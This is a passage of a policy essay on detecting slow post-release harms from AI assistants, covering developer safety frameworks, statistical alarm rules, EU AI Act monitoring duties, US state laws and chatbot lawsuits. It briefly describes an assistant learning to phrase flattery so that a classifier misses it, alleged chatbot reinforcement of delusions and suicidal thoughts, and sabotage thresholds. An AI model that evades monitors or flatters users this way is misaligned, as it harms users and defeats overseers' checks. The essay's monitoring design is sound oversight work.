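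Incidents work well as triggers when a fault is obvious. Users complained about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but someone who is slowly losing confidence in their own judgement has no particular event to report. A developer therefore needs several kinds of trigger, including at least one based on what users do.

### What the leading developers commit to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when a model needs new tests or safeguards. The frameworks focus on severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

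In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing one, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

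Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used the framework's capability levels in October.

| Developer | Regular date | Change in the model | Closest to a change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report every 3–6 months | Analysis of a significantly more capable model | A threshold for AI systems that are "highly relied on" and could carry out sabotage |
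| OpenAI | Decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | Update after a material change in capabilities | Update if a model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase risk |
| Google DeepMind | Yearly review of the framework itself | New assessment if a capability gain could undermine the case for release | Safety cases "may be updated" after monitoring |

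Anthropic's threshold could in principle apply to an unchanged model, because an organisation can come to rely on a model more without any update. But it concerns sabotage, at first mainly inside AI companies, that makes a global catastrophe more likely, so it would not apply to a hospital whose staff forgot how to write discharge letters because they relied on a model.

OpenAI's commitment on use comes closest to what the hypothetical assistant needs. It applies to models covered by the EU AI Act, but someone must already have reason to think that the risk has grown. OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is necessary, but it will not consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, even if its users have changed.

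Slow harms also fit badly with the five criteria OpenAI uses to choose which risks to track under the older framework. One criterion is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", and the loss of a skill could become irremediable once nobody is left to teach it. But another is that tests of the model's capabilities must closely track the potential for harm, which they can't do if the harm grows while capabilities stay the same.

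None of the three frameworks obliges a developer to retest a model because people check its answers less or because a school has reorganised around it. That limit is reasonable for documents about catastrophe, where a model's abilities matter most. Anthropic says that its usage policy and research on societal impacts address other risks, and OpenAI studies emotional well-being separately. But these efforts can substitute for a trigger only if someone has to act on the findings.

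Capability triggers can lead a developer to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of this evidence and partly because of a security incident. Its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1.

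### How large a rise sets off an alarm

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant wants to track severe reality distortion potential, which Sharma and colleagues found in 0.076% of Claude conversations. A weekly sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 76 cases. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation close to its square root, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average has its line at:

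76 + 3 × √76 ≈ 102

The rate must rise by about a third before the count in a typical week reaches this line. The next table shows how the line depends on the sample, and how long the average count would take to reach it if the rate grew by 2% a month.

| Weekly sample | Expected cases | Alarm line | Rise needed | Time at 2% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 16 | 109% | 37 months |
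| 100,000 | 76 | 102 | 34% | 15 months |
| 1 million | 760 | 843 | 11% | 5 months |

A single week's count will often cross the line sooner by chance. With 100,000 conversations, there is about a 50% chance of at least one alarm by the eighth month. But at that point the next week's count would fall back below the line more than 90% of the time, so a team that waited for a second high week would probably dismiss the alarm as a fluke.

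Analysing more conversations takes few resources, but it also makes the alarm more sensitive to changes other than a rise in harm. If the developer analysed all 50 million conversations a week, a rise of 1.5% would set off the alarm, and a new classifier or the start of the school holidays could easily cause a rise of that size.

### Adding up small excesses

A weekly alarm ignores all earlier weeks, so ten slightly high counts in a row have no more effect than one. A cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excesses:

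new total = old total + this week's count − 80

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The developer subtracts 80 instead of 76 because it wants to detect a lasting rise of about 10%, to 84, and 80 is halfway between 76 and 84. The total therefore tends to shrink in an ordinary week. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, here 43.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
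| Cases | 84 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 86 | 90 | 87 |
| Running total | 4 | 3 | 11 | 22 | 28 | 38 | 45 |

The alarm sounds in week 7, although no single week came near 102. The developer can choose a lower limit to get an earlier warning, but it will have more false alarms. These figures are approximate and assume that counts vary only by chance:

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a lasting 10% rise |
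|---|---|---|
| One week above 102 | 10 years | 45 weeks |
| Running total above 43 | 10 years | 12 weeks |
| Running total above 30 | 2.7 years | 8 weeks |
| Running total above 20 | 10 months | 6 weeks |

At the same rate of false alarms, the running total detects the 10% rise almost four times as fast. It helps less with the drift of 2% a month, because the early excesses are tiny, but it still shortens the typical wait for detection from nearly eight months to about five.

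If each measure sets off one false alarm every ten years on average, a developer that tracks 50 measures should expect about five a year. Each false alarm takes up staff time and may require people to read more private conversations. If false alarms become common, staff will start to ignore alarms.

The running total also depends heavily on a correct baseline. If the true average had always been 80 instead of 76, the test would give a false alarm about every eight months. A single week's count can easily differ from the true average by four, so the developer should average at least six months of counts from a period when it has good reason to think the system was working well. Real counts probably vary more than this calculation assumes, since one user may have several such conversations in a week. The developer should measure the variation in past weeks and set the limit accordingly.

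### How triggers fail

A developer can miss a slow change if it resets the baseline at each release. Suppose it updates the invented assistant every two months, and each update raises the number of cases by 8%. If it compares each version only with the one before, no update comes close to the one-third rise that sets off the weekly alarm, yet after six updates the total rise is 59%. With the original baseline of 76, the average count would have passed 102 after the fourth update, which is enough to set off the alarm. The developer should therefore compare each version with both its predecessor and the first release.

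Google DeepMind avoids this problem when it looks for capability gains by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains add up until they require another assessment. However, if a model reaches an alert threshold while still far from the dangerous level, the response may include moving the threshold. This is sensible when the threshold gives early warning of a known danger and experts have examined the model. But nobody knows the dangerous level for slow harm, so moving the threshold there could hide the change it was meant to detect.

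A threshold is also of little use if people choose it after seeing the data. A manager who sees 104 cases can argue that the threshold should have been 111, four standard deviations above the average. The opposite error is to search 50 measures for one that looks alarming and report only that one. The developer can prevent both errors by giving its thresholds to someone outside the product team before collecting the data, and by applying any change only to later periods.

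Dates can slip in the same way. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy versions records that in 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic explained that the delay had allowed better tests, and it extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial and the reason is plausible, but the longer interval doubled the time a problem could go unexamined. A developer that needs more time for thorough tests could still run a short, simple check at the original interval.

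Staff may also learn to satisfy a measure without fixing the problem. If a hospital expects doctors to edit at least 5% of drafts, some will change a comma just to meet the target. A developer that trains its assistant to avoid a classifier's flags may teach it to express the same flattery in words the classifier doesn't recognise. Suppose the rate of harmful conversations stays at 100 per 100,000, but the classifier's detection rate falls from 80% to 50%. Reported cases drop from 80 to 50 per 100,000, so the team appears to have greatly reduced harm.

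To guard against this, the developer needs a second measure that nobody uses for training or bonuses. Reviewers could read conversations that the classifier scored just below its cut-off, if the users have agreed to it. Reading random conversations would be inefficient, because at a rate of 0.076%, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain one case or none.

Finally, an alarm is useful only if someone has to respond to it. OpenAI's monitoring of its own research is a good example. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so pausing is the default. This rule covers training runs and other uses of powerful models with tools, where harm can happen in minutes. When users change slowly, a deadline of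 days or weeks is enough, but the same default can apply.

The public frameworks are less specific about who must respond. Google DeepMind writes that it has clearly allocated responsibilities, but names no role. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that version's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement. Teams can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded that team in July, which OpenAI disputes. A developer should assign each alarm to a named person with a deputy, and reassign it before any reorganisation takes effect.

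A developer can also withdraw a default action. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic now promises to delay only in limited circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over competitors. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a race to build powerful models, but much less so for the invented assistant, where the default action might be to change a setting or restore a training course.

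### A trigger sheet for the invented assistant

The developer and the hospital group could agree on the sheet below before the assistant goes into use. If the person responsible has not recorded a decision by the deadline, the default action takes effect. The numbers are illustrative, and each organisation would need to set its own from its baseline.

| Measure | Threshold | Who must respond | Deadline | Default action |
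|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential in 100,000 conversations a week | One week above 102 cases, or a running total above 43 | Developer's head of user safety | 5 working days | Turn on stricter instructions for personal conversations, tested in advance |
| Score on 1,000 fixed prompts | A fall of more than 2 points on any trait after an update | Developer's release manager | 24 hours | Restore the previous version |
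| Personal advice as a share of conversations | 15%, up from 10% at release | Developer's head of evaluation | 30 days | Run the release tests again with current users' prompts, and delay new features for personal use |
| Planted errors that a panel of users finds each quarter | Fewer than half, if they found two thirds at the start | Developer's head of research | 30 days | Show sources and a reminder to check beside every factual answer |
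| Serious errors in letters doctors write without the assistant | A rise of 5 points more than at the comparison hospital | Hospital group's medical director | 30 days | Restore the full training course |
| Proposal to cut training or remove a check | Any proposal | Hospital group's medical director | Before the change takes effect | The change does not go ahead |
| Death or serious injury that may involve the assistant | One case | Developer's safety lead on duty | 24 hours | Switch off the feature involved |
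| Time since the last full review | Six months | Developer's chief executive | The review date | Release no new features until the review is complete |

The trigger in the personal advice row is a change in what people use the assistant for, and the trigger in the proposals row is an institution's decision, before it has any effect. Either trigger can require action even if the model and every measured harm stay the same. Existing frameworks have no equivalent of either.

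The default actions are designed to be easy to undo because some alarms will be false. If the alarm about doctors' letters is false, the hospital group will have given each new doctor nine hours of training it had planned to cut. But the doctors who could teach the course may have left by the time the next review begins if the group ignores a correct alarm.

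## What the law requires after release

The developer and the hospital group would set the thresholds on this sheet themselves, and either could drop them later. The law also requires some developers and deployers to monitor systems after release, report harm and sometimes repeat the checks. The EU AI Act has the most detailed of these rules, but they mainly cover systems it classes as high-risk.

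A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must check under EU safety law, as with many medical devices. Or its developer can intend it for a use on the Act's list, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes exam scoring and CV sorting among these uses. The invented assistant answers questions and drafts text, so it probably isn't high-risk, even when doctors use it for discharge letters.

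### Duties under the AI Act

The Act calls the developer the "provider", and another organisation can take over that role.

| Article | Who must act | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Provider | Monitor the system throughout its life, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, warn others of a risk and suspend use |
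| 25 | Deployer or other third party | Take on the provider's duties after certain changes |
| 43(4) | Provider | Put the system through a new assessment after a substantial modification |

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing evidence about a product after it is on sale. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must "actively and systematically" collect data on performance and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

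Article 73 covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to harm such as a death or serious damage to health, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The provider must report an incident once it finds that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. Duties triggered by incidents, including this one, miss slow harms such as doctors' loss of skill.

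Deployers are best placed to notice slow changes. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists monitoring among their duties under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. But the Act requires them to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", so a hospital may look only for the problems the provider mentioned.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act on July 27, 2026. It postponed most of the high-risk rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Those rules will start on August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

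The template for the monitoring plan will also now be voluntary instead of binding. The Commission must publish it, along with guidance, by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules start. Legislators wanted to let providers adapt their monitoring to their own organisation, but two providers of similar systems may then measure quite different things.

Articles 72 and 73 formally apply already, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III and these articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives August 2, 2026 as their start date for some regulated products. They probably have little effect yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk haven't started to apply, and neither have the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor compliance with.

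An exemption for older systems matters more for slow harms. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Changes in its users and their institutions do not end the exemption, which also covers new copies of the same system. A company could therefore sell an unchanged CV-sorting tool to new employers for years after 2027 without any duty under the Act to monitor its effect on hiring. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, August 2, 2030.

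The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. The office can order a company to keep data the office needs to check compliance, which could prevent the routine deletion of useful evidence. National authorities still supervise most outside deployers. If the invented assistant were high-risk, the AI Office would normally supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise the hospital group, so neither supervisor would automatically have both the conversations and the staffing records.

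### What counts as a substantial modification

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces the definition. A substantial modification is a change to an AI system after release that meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.
- It affects compliance with those requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

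The system must then go through a new assessment, even if only its current deployer will keep using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

The definition covers only a change "to an AI system", and the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If users change their habits while the software and documents stay the same, neither the system nor its intended purpose has changed, so the definition doesn't cover individual adaptation or composition change on their own. Institutional adaptation is harder to classify, because an organisation can decide to give a system a new purpose.

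The Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification, but the AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 19 deal with the earlier question of whether a system is high-risk, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The closest existing guidance is the Commission's 2022 guide to EU product rules, known as the Blue Guide. CERRE draws a rule of thumb from it that a change is substantial if it requires new safeguards because it adds a danger, makes an existing one worse or goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered.

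### A retrained model

In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks job applicants, then regularly retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications. The system's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for this in the first assessment and the shift stays within the limits the vendor set, the retraining isn't a substantial modification.

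Suppose the retailer also starts using the system to choose existing staff for promotion, adds their performance reviews and attendance data, and has it analyse applicants' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider and require a new assessment. Vendors therefore have an incentive to describe future changes broadly in the first assessment, so that fewer updates count as unplanned.

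A planned update to one AI system can still cause problems in another. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses this score to set how readily it sounds an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it with, and may work less well although nobody has altered it. The update may not count as a substantial modification of either system. Article 72 is more useful here because it requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems.

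Retraining the invented assistant would not be a substantial modification under the Act, because a system that isn't high-risk has no initial conformity assessment to depart from. Separate guidelines cover changes to general-purpose models. An organisation that fine-tunes one becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specifies who must ensure that a smaller change complies. If the hospital group fine-tuned the assistant's model on its own letters, perhaps nobody would have to update the model's documentation.

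### An unchanged assistant used as a therapist

Suppose a million people start using the invented assistant as a therapist. The developer has never changed it or advertised it for this purpose, so there is no substantial modification. The users don't become providers by giving it a new purpose either, because Article 25 applies to businesses and other third parties in the supply chain, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity.

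Therapy also isn't among the Act's listed high-risk uses. Using the assistant for therapy could bring it under medical device law, but whether that law applies, too, depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends. If the developer began to market the assistant as a treatment for depression, the assistant's legal position would change at once, even if its weights and instructions stayed the same.

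The Act's prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people have applied to every AI system since February 2025. They apply only when a system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. An assistant that is merely too agreeable probably wouldn't meet this standard, although a user who confides in it every night for a year might still come to harm.

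### A hospital that drops its second reader

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to mark possible cancers on breast scans, and two radiologists then read each scan. To save money, the hospital drops the second radiologist. In a year with 100,000 scans, 600 of them showing a cancer, the results might be:

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marks | 510 (85%) | 510 (85%) |
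| Cancers found in the end | 570 (95%) | 540 (90%) |
| Cancers missed | 30 | 60 |

The number of missed cancers doubles while the software performs exactly as before.

The legal result depends largely on the software's documentation. If the instructions require two radiologists, the hospital breaches its Article 26 duty to follow them by using only one. It may also have changed the software's intended purpose, which includes the "specific context and conditions of use", and could then become the provider. If the instructions only require review by a qualified person, one radiologist is enough and the hospital needs no new assessment.

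CERRE proposes that the Commission's guidelines list changes to human oversight among those that can affect compliance. Decisions like the hospital's would then be more likely to count as substantial modifications. But the definition requires a change "to an AI system", and guidelines can't alter that, so a court might not accept that a staffing decision qualifies.

An organisation can clearly become a provider without changing the software if it deliberately gives a general assistant a high-risk purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, this would happen if the invented hospital group started using its assistant to triage emergency patients, a use on the Act's high-risk list. The assistant's developer would then have to share technical documents, disclose known failures and provide access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these duties and added fines for breaching them.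 But the developer can avoid them by clearly stating that its system is not to be made high-risk.

The law is less clear about gradual changes in use. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general AI assistant. HR staff first use it to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates, though they still rank the candidates by hand. No manager decided to deploy a recruitment system. CERRE recommends that the guidelines cover such cases, but warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of AI into providers of high-risk systems.

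### Whether monitoring fills the gap

For high-risk systems, the monitoring duties can cover some changes in how people use them. Among other requirements, providers must keep checking that a system meets the Act's rules on human oversight, which include enabling the people overseeing it to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. If radiologists begin to accept every suggestion within seconds, the provider arguably has evidence that its system no longer meets this requirement. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into systems that continue to learn.

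But Article 72 says only that deployers "may" provide data, and it doesn't mention override rates, staffing or unaided skill. In the breast-scan example, a monitoring plan that tracked only the software's 85% would show no change. The law also doesn't specify how much errors must rise before someone has to test the system again. The Omnibus weakened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must "take measures to support" that understanding.

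The Commission could close part of the gap by using its voluntary template to ask providers to agree with deployers on two or three measures of human performance, such as the number of cancers eventually found. Many companies would probably adopt these measures, since following the template would be the easiest way to show that a plan is adequate. This change would do nothing for assistants that aren't high-risk.

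### What the code of practice asks of general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the models underneath general assistants. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale. Their developers must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply.

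The code comes closer to covering a change in use than the high-risk rules do. Developers that sign it promise to monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback and contact with affected groups. They also promise to update their risk report if the reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold. The code lists a material change in how people use the model as one example. OpenAI's governance framework includes a commitment that closely follows this part of the code.

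The code is limited by the risks it covers. Signatories must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other possible risks to public health and society, so a developer could include emotional dependence among millions of users. But the developer could also reasonably conclude that dependence isn't a systemic risk, in which case the model's new use as a therapist would not require an update.

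Incident reports under the code cover serious harm to mental health, which helps in the therapist case, but someone still has to connect the harm to the model. The code also requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for assigning them.

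### State laws in the US

Two kinds of state law in the US apply to general assistants after release. The first concerns the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, has a shorter usual reporting deadline of 72 hours.

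These laws are about catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition would not cover a million people slowly losing confidence in their own judgement, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

The second kind of law covers companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's took effect in January 2026 and imposes similar duties, with extra protection for minors. From July 2027, it also requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean more people in crisis,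 better detection or more users.

California's definition could cover the invented assistant even though its developer never intended it as a companion. The definition includes any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, unless people use it only for purposes such as customer service. The EU's high-risk rules miss the therapist case because they depend instead on what the developer intends. But the duties in California's law are narrow, so an operator that handles suicidal messages correctly can comply while its users become steadily more dependent.

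### Approving changes in advance

US medical device law offers a way to reduce the burden of repeated assessments. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. According to the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test and release each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

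A plan for the invented breast-scan software might allow retraining on new scans every three months. The manufacturer could release a new version only if that version marked at least 85% of cancers in a fixed test set and did no worse than the old one for any age group. Otherwise, the old version would stay in use. A change outside the plan could still require a new application.

This works well for changes to the model, because the manufacturer controls the model and can test it before release, but it can't prevent a hospital from dropping a radiologist. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It listed changes in user behaviour and clinical workflow among the possible causes of worse performance, and asked what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties.

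### Proposals for clearer rules

CERRE makes six recommendations for the Commission's guidelines:

1. Give criteria and lists of examples for changes that affect compliance.
2. Explain when a change of purpose is large enough to count.
3. Say how the rules apply to general-purpose and agentic systems, which usually have no initial assessment to serve as a baseline.
4. Clarify when a test on real users, such as an A/B test, counts as releasing a new version.
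5. Set out what developers and deployers must tell each other, since the Act doesn't seem to require a company that modifies a system to inform its original developer.
6. Use terms consistently across EU laws and coordinate the authorities.

CERRE's main objection to a broad definition of substantial modification is that companies would stop improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. The concern is serious because a delayed update can leave a known fault in place. The exemption for older systems already gives companies a similar reason to avoid changes, since a significant redesign brings an exempt product under the Act. But according to the Blue Guide, manufacturers needn't repeat tests on parts a change doesn't affect, so a new assessment may take less work than companies fear. CERRE's study is part of a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft,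 which would all benefit from a narrow definition, although CERRE says its work is independent.

CERRE also suggests a compromise in which routine updates would not need a new assessment, but someone would periodically check whether many small updates had added up to a substantial modification. The hypothetical developer whose six updates each raised harmful cases by 8% would fail this check, even though each update would pass if assessed separately. CERRE cautions that the extra work has to be weighed against the benefit.

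The objection is much weaker against a duty to reassess a system when its users or institutions change. Such a duty wouldn't make updates more expensive, because it would apply whether or not the developer had updated anything. It could, however, discourage developers from looking for evidence of a change if they had to pay for a new assessment only when they found some. A fixed review date would avoid this, because the developer would have to carry out the review regardless of what it had chosen to measure.

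## Who must act when a change is found

A review on a fixed date ensures that someone looks for harmful changes, but the person who finds one often can't act on it. One organisation may see evidence of the change, another may control the system, and a third may control the work it is used for. The people harmed may belong to none of them.

| Party | Sees the signal | Can change the system | Can change the surrounding practice | Bears the harm |
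|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations and complaints | Yes, if it hosts the model | No, beyond advice and contract terms | Lawsuits and lost customers |
| Deployer | Staffing, training and error records | Some settings, or switching it off | Yes | Lost skill and claims from patients or pupils |
| Regulator | Mostly what others report | By order, where the law allows | Through rules on staffing and training | Very little |
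| Independent researchers | Trials, surveys and donated histories | No | No | None |
| Users | Their own experience | A few settings | Their own habits | Much of it |

A developer's ability to detect and respond to changes depends on how it released the model. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, point out that OpenAI can learn how customers use a model it hosts and can change that model at once. Meta learns little about how people use Llama 3 after publishing its weights, so more of the responsibility shifts to the companies that build on the model or host it. Deployers don't see all use either, since staff may use AI services through personal accounts.

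Some of the people harmed never use the system. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) counts them as a separate group, which includes job applicants whom an AI system discriminates against. In the invented hospital group, a patient whose discharge letter gives the wrong dose has no reason to connect the error with a training course that the hospital cut a year earlier.

### Where to put the main duty

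Developers can detect patterns across millions of conversations, including harms too rare for any one customer to notice, and they can fix a fault for everyone at once. If an assistant severely harms 1 user in 100,000, a school with 1,000 pupils has only a 1% chance of seeing a case. Stein and Dunlop want each large company to make a senior member of staff, with a support team, accountable for risks after release. But a developer has no authority to change a hospital's rota or training. If developers were legally responsible for everything their customers did, they would probably forbid useful applications or demand intrusive records from every customer.

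Deployers hold the records of their own decisions. A hospital already owes its patients competent care, whatever software it uses. However, a deployer can rarely tell whether its own practice or an unannounced update caused a problem, and a small school has nobody who could find out. The deployer may also prefer not to know, because the change that caused the harm may also have saved it money.

Public bodies can order companies to share information and can combine evidence from many of them. Only they might be able to fix some problems that no single company can, such as application letters from which employers no longer learn anything. But governments often act slowly and lack technical staff. Stein and Dunlop warn that political freedom would suffer if governments scanned people's conversations with AI.

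It seems best to require the party that can change the system or the practice to do so, and to require the party that sees a problem first to tell the one that can fix it. If nobody knows the cause, the developer should investigate first, because it can rerun its fixed prompts within hours. Without a rule like this, organisations tend to blame one another, which Pratt and Tanjaya call "finger-pointing".

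### Why companies gain little from looking

A company that studies whether its product causes harm creates records that a court may later see. Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents victims' families, bases its Tumbler Ridge suits partly on what OpenAI allegedly knew before the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence is harder to use when staff have already read the attacker's account.

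Suppose the hypothetical assistant has a 20% chance of causing harm that victims could sue over. If the developer studies the problem and fixes it promptly, it halves the damages, but the study makes it more likely to lose in court. These figures are invented.

| | No study | Study and prompt fix |
|---|---|---|
| Damages if it loses | $200 million | $100 million |
| Chance of losing if courts focus on what it knew | 10% | 40% |
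| Expected cost | $4 million | $8 million |
| Chance of losing if courts also penalise a failure to look | 40% | 40% |
| Expected cost | $16 million | $8 million |

If courts focus on what the developer knew, the developer saves $4 million by not doing the study, even though the study would halve the harm. If courts treat a failure to look as seriously as a failure to act, doing the study saves the developer $8 million. The example leaves out other reasons to look, such as keeping customers, and a careful study could also help a company defend itself.

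Companies have little to gain from publishing what they find. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that organisations lack incentives to report incidents, and that customers have to want monitoring before anyone will pay for it. When OpenAI published its estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis, it gave critics numbers to quote, while a competitor that never made such estimates has none to be quoted. Pratt and Tanjaya found that model developers collect some information about the effects of their products but generally don't share it.

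### What the lawsuits have decided

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records. In the most important ruling, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, go ahead. Garcia's teenage son had died by suicide after using the service.

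In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle several lawsuits, including ones over the suicides of two teenagers (Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists the filings). The courts dismissed the settled cases in October. That same month, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI was bankrupt. A settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused the harm, and a bankrupt company may be unable to compensate anyone who sues later.

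The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior* (2026) quotes the lawyers' motion, which discussed eight of the cases, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). In August, more than two years after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the coordinated cases, the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). A separate suit over a death, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is proceeding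 in federal court, where a judge refused in April to halt it in favour of the state cases (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes two legal problems the plaintiffs face. Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but US courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product. Negligence claims will probably depend on whether the chatbot caused the death, which differs from case to case.

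On October 14, eight states filed suits that may avoid part of the second problem. Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. To show that a company misled the public, a state generally doesn't have to prove what caused a particular death. The complaints also list damage to critical thinking among the harms, a slow change of the kind that individual victims rarely sue over. But if the states win on these grounds, other developers may say less about safety.

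### Product liability in the EU

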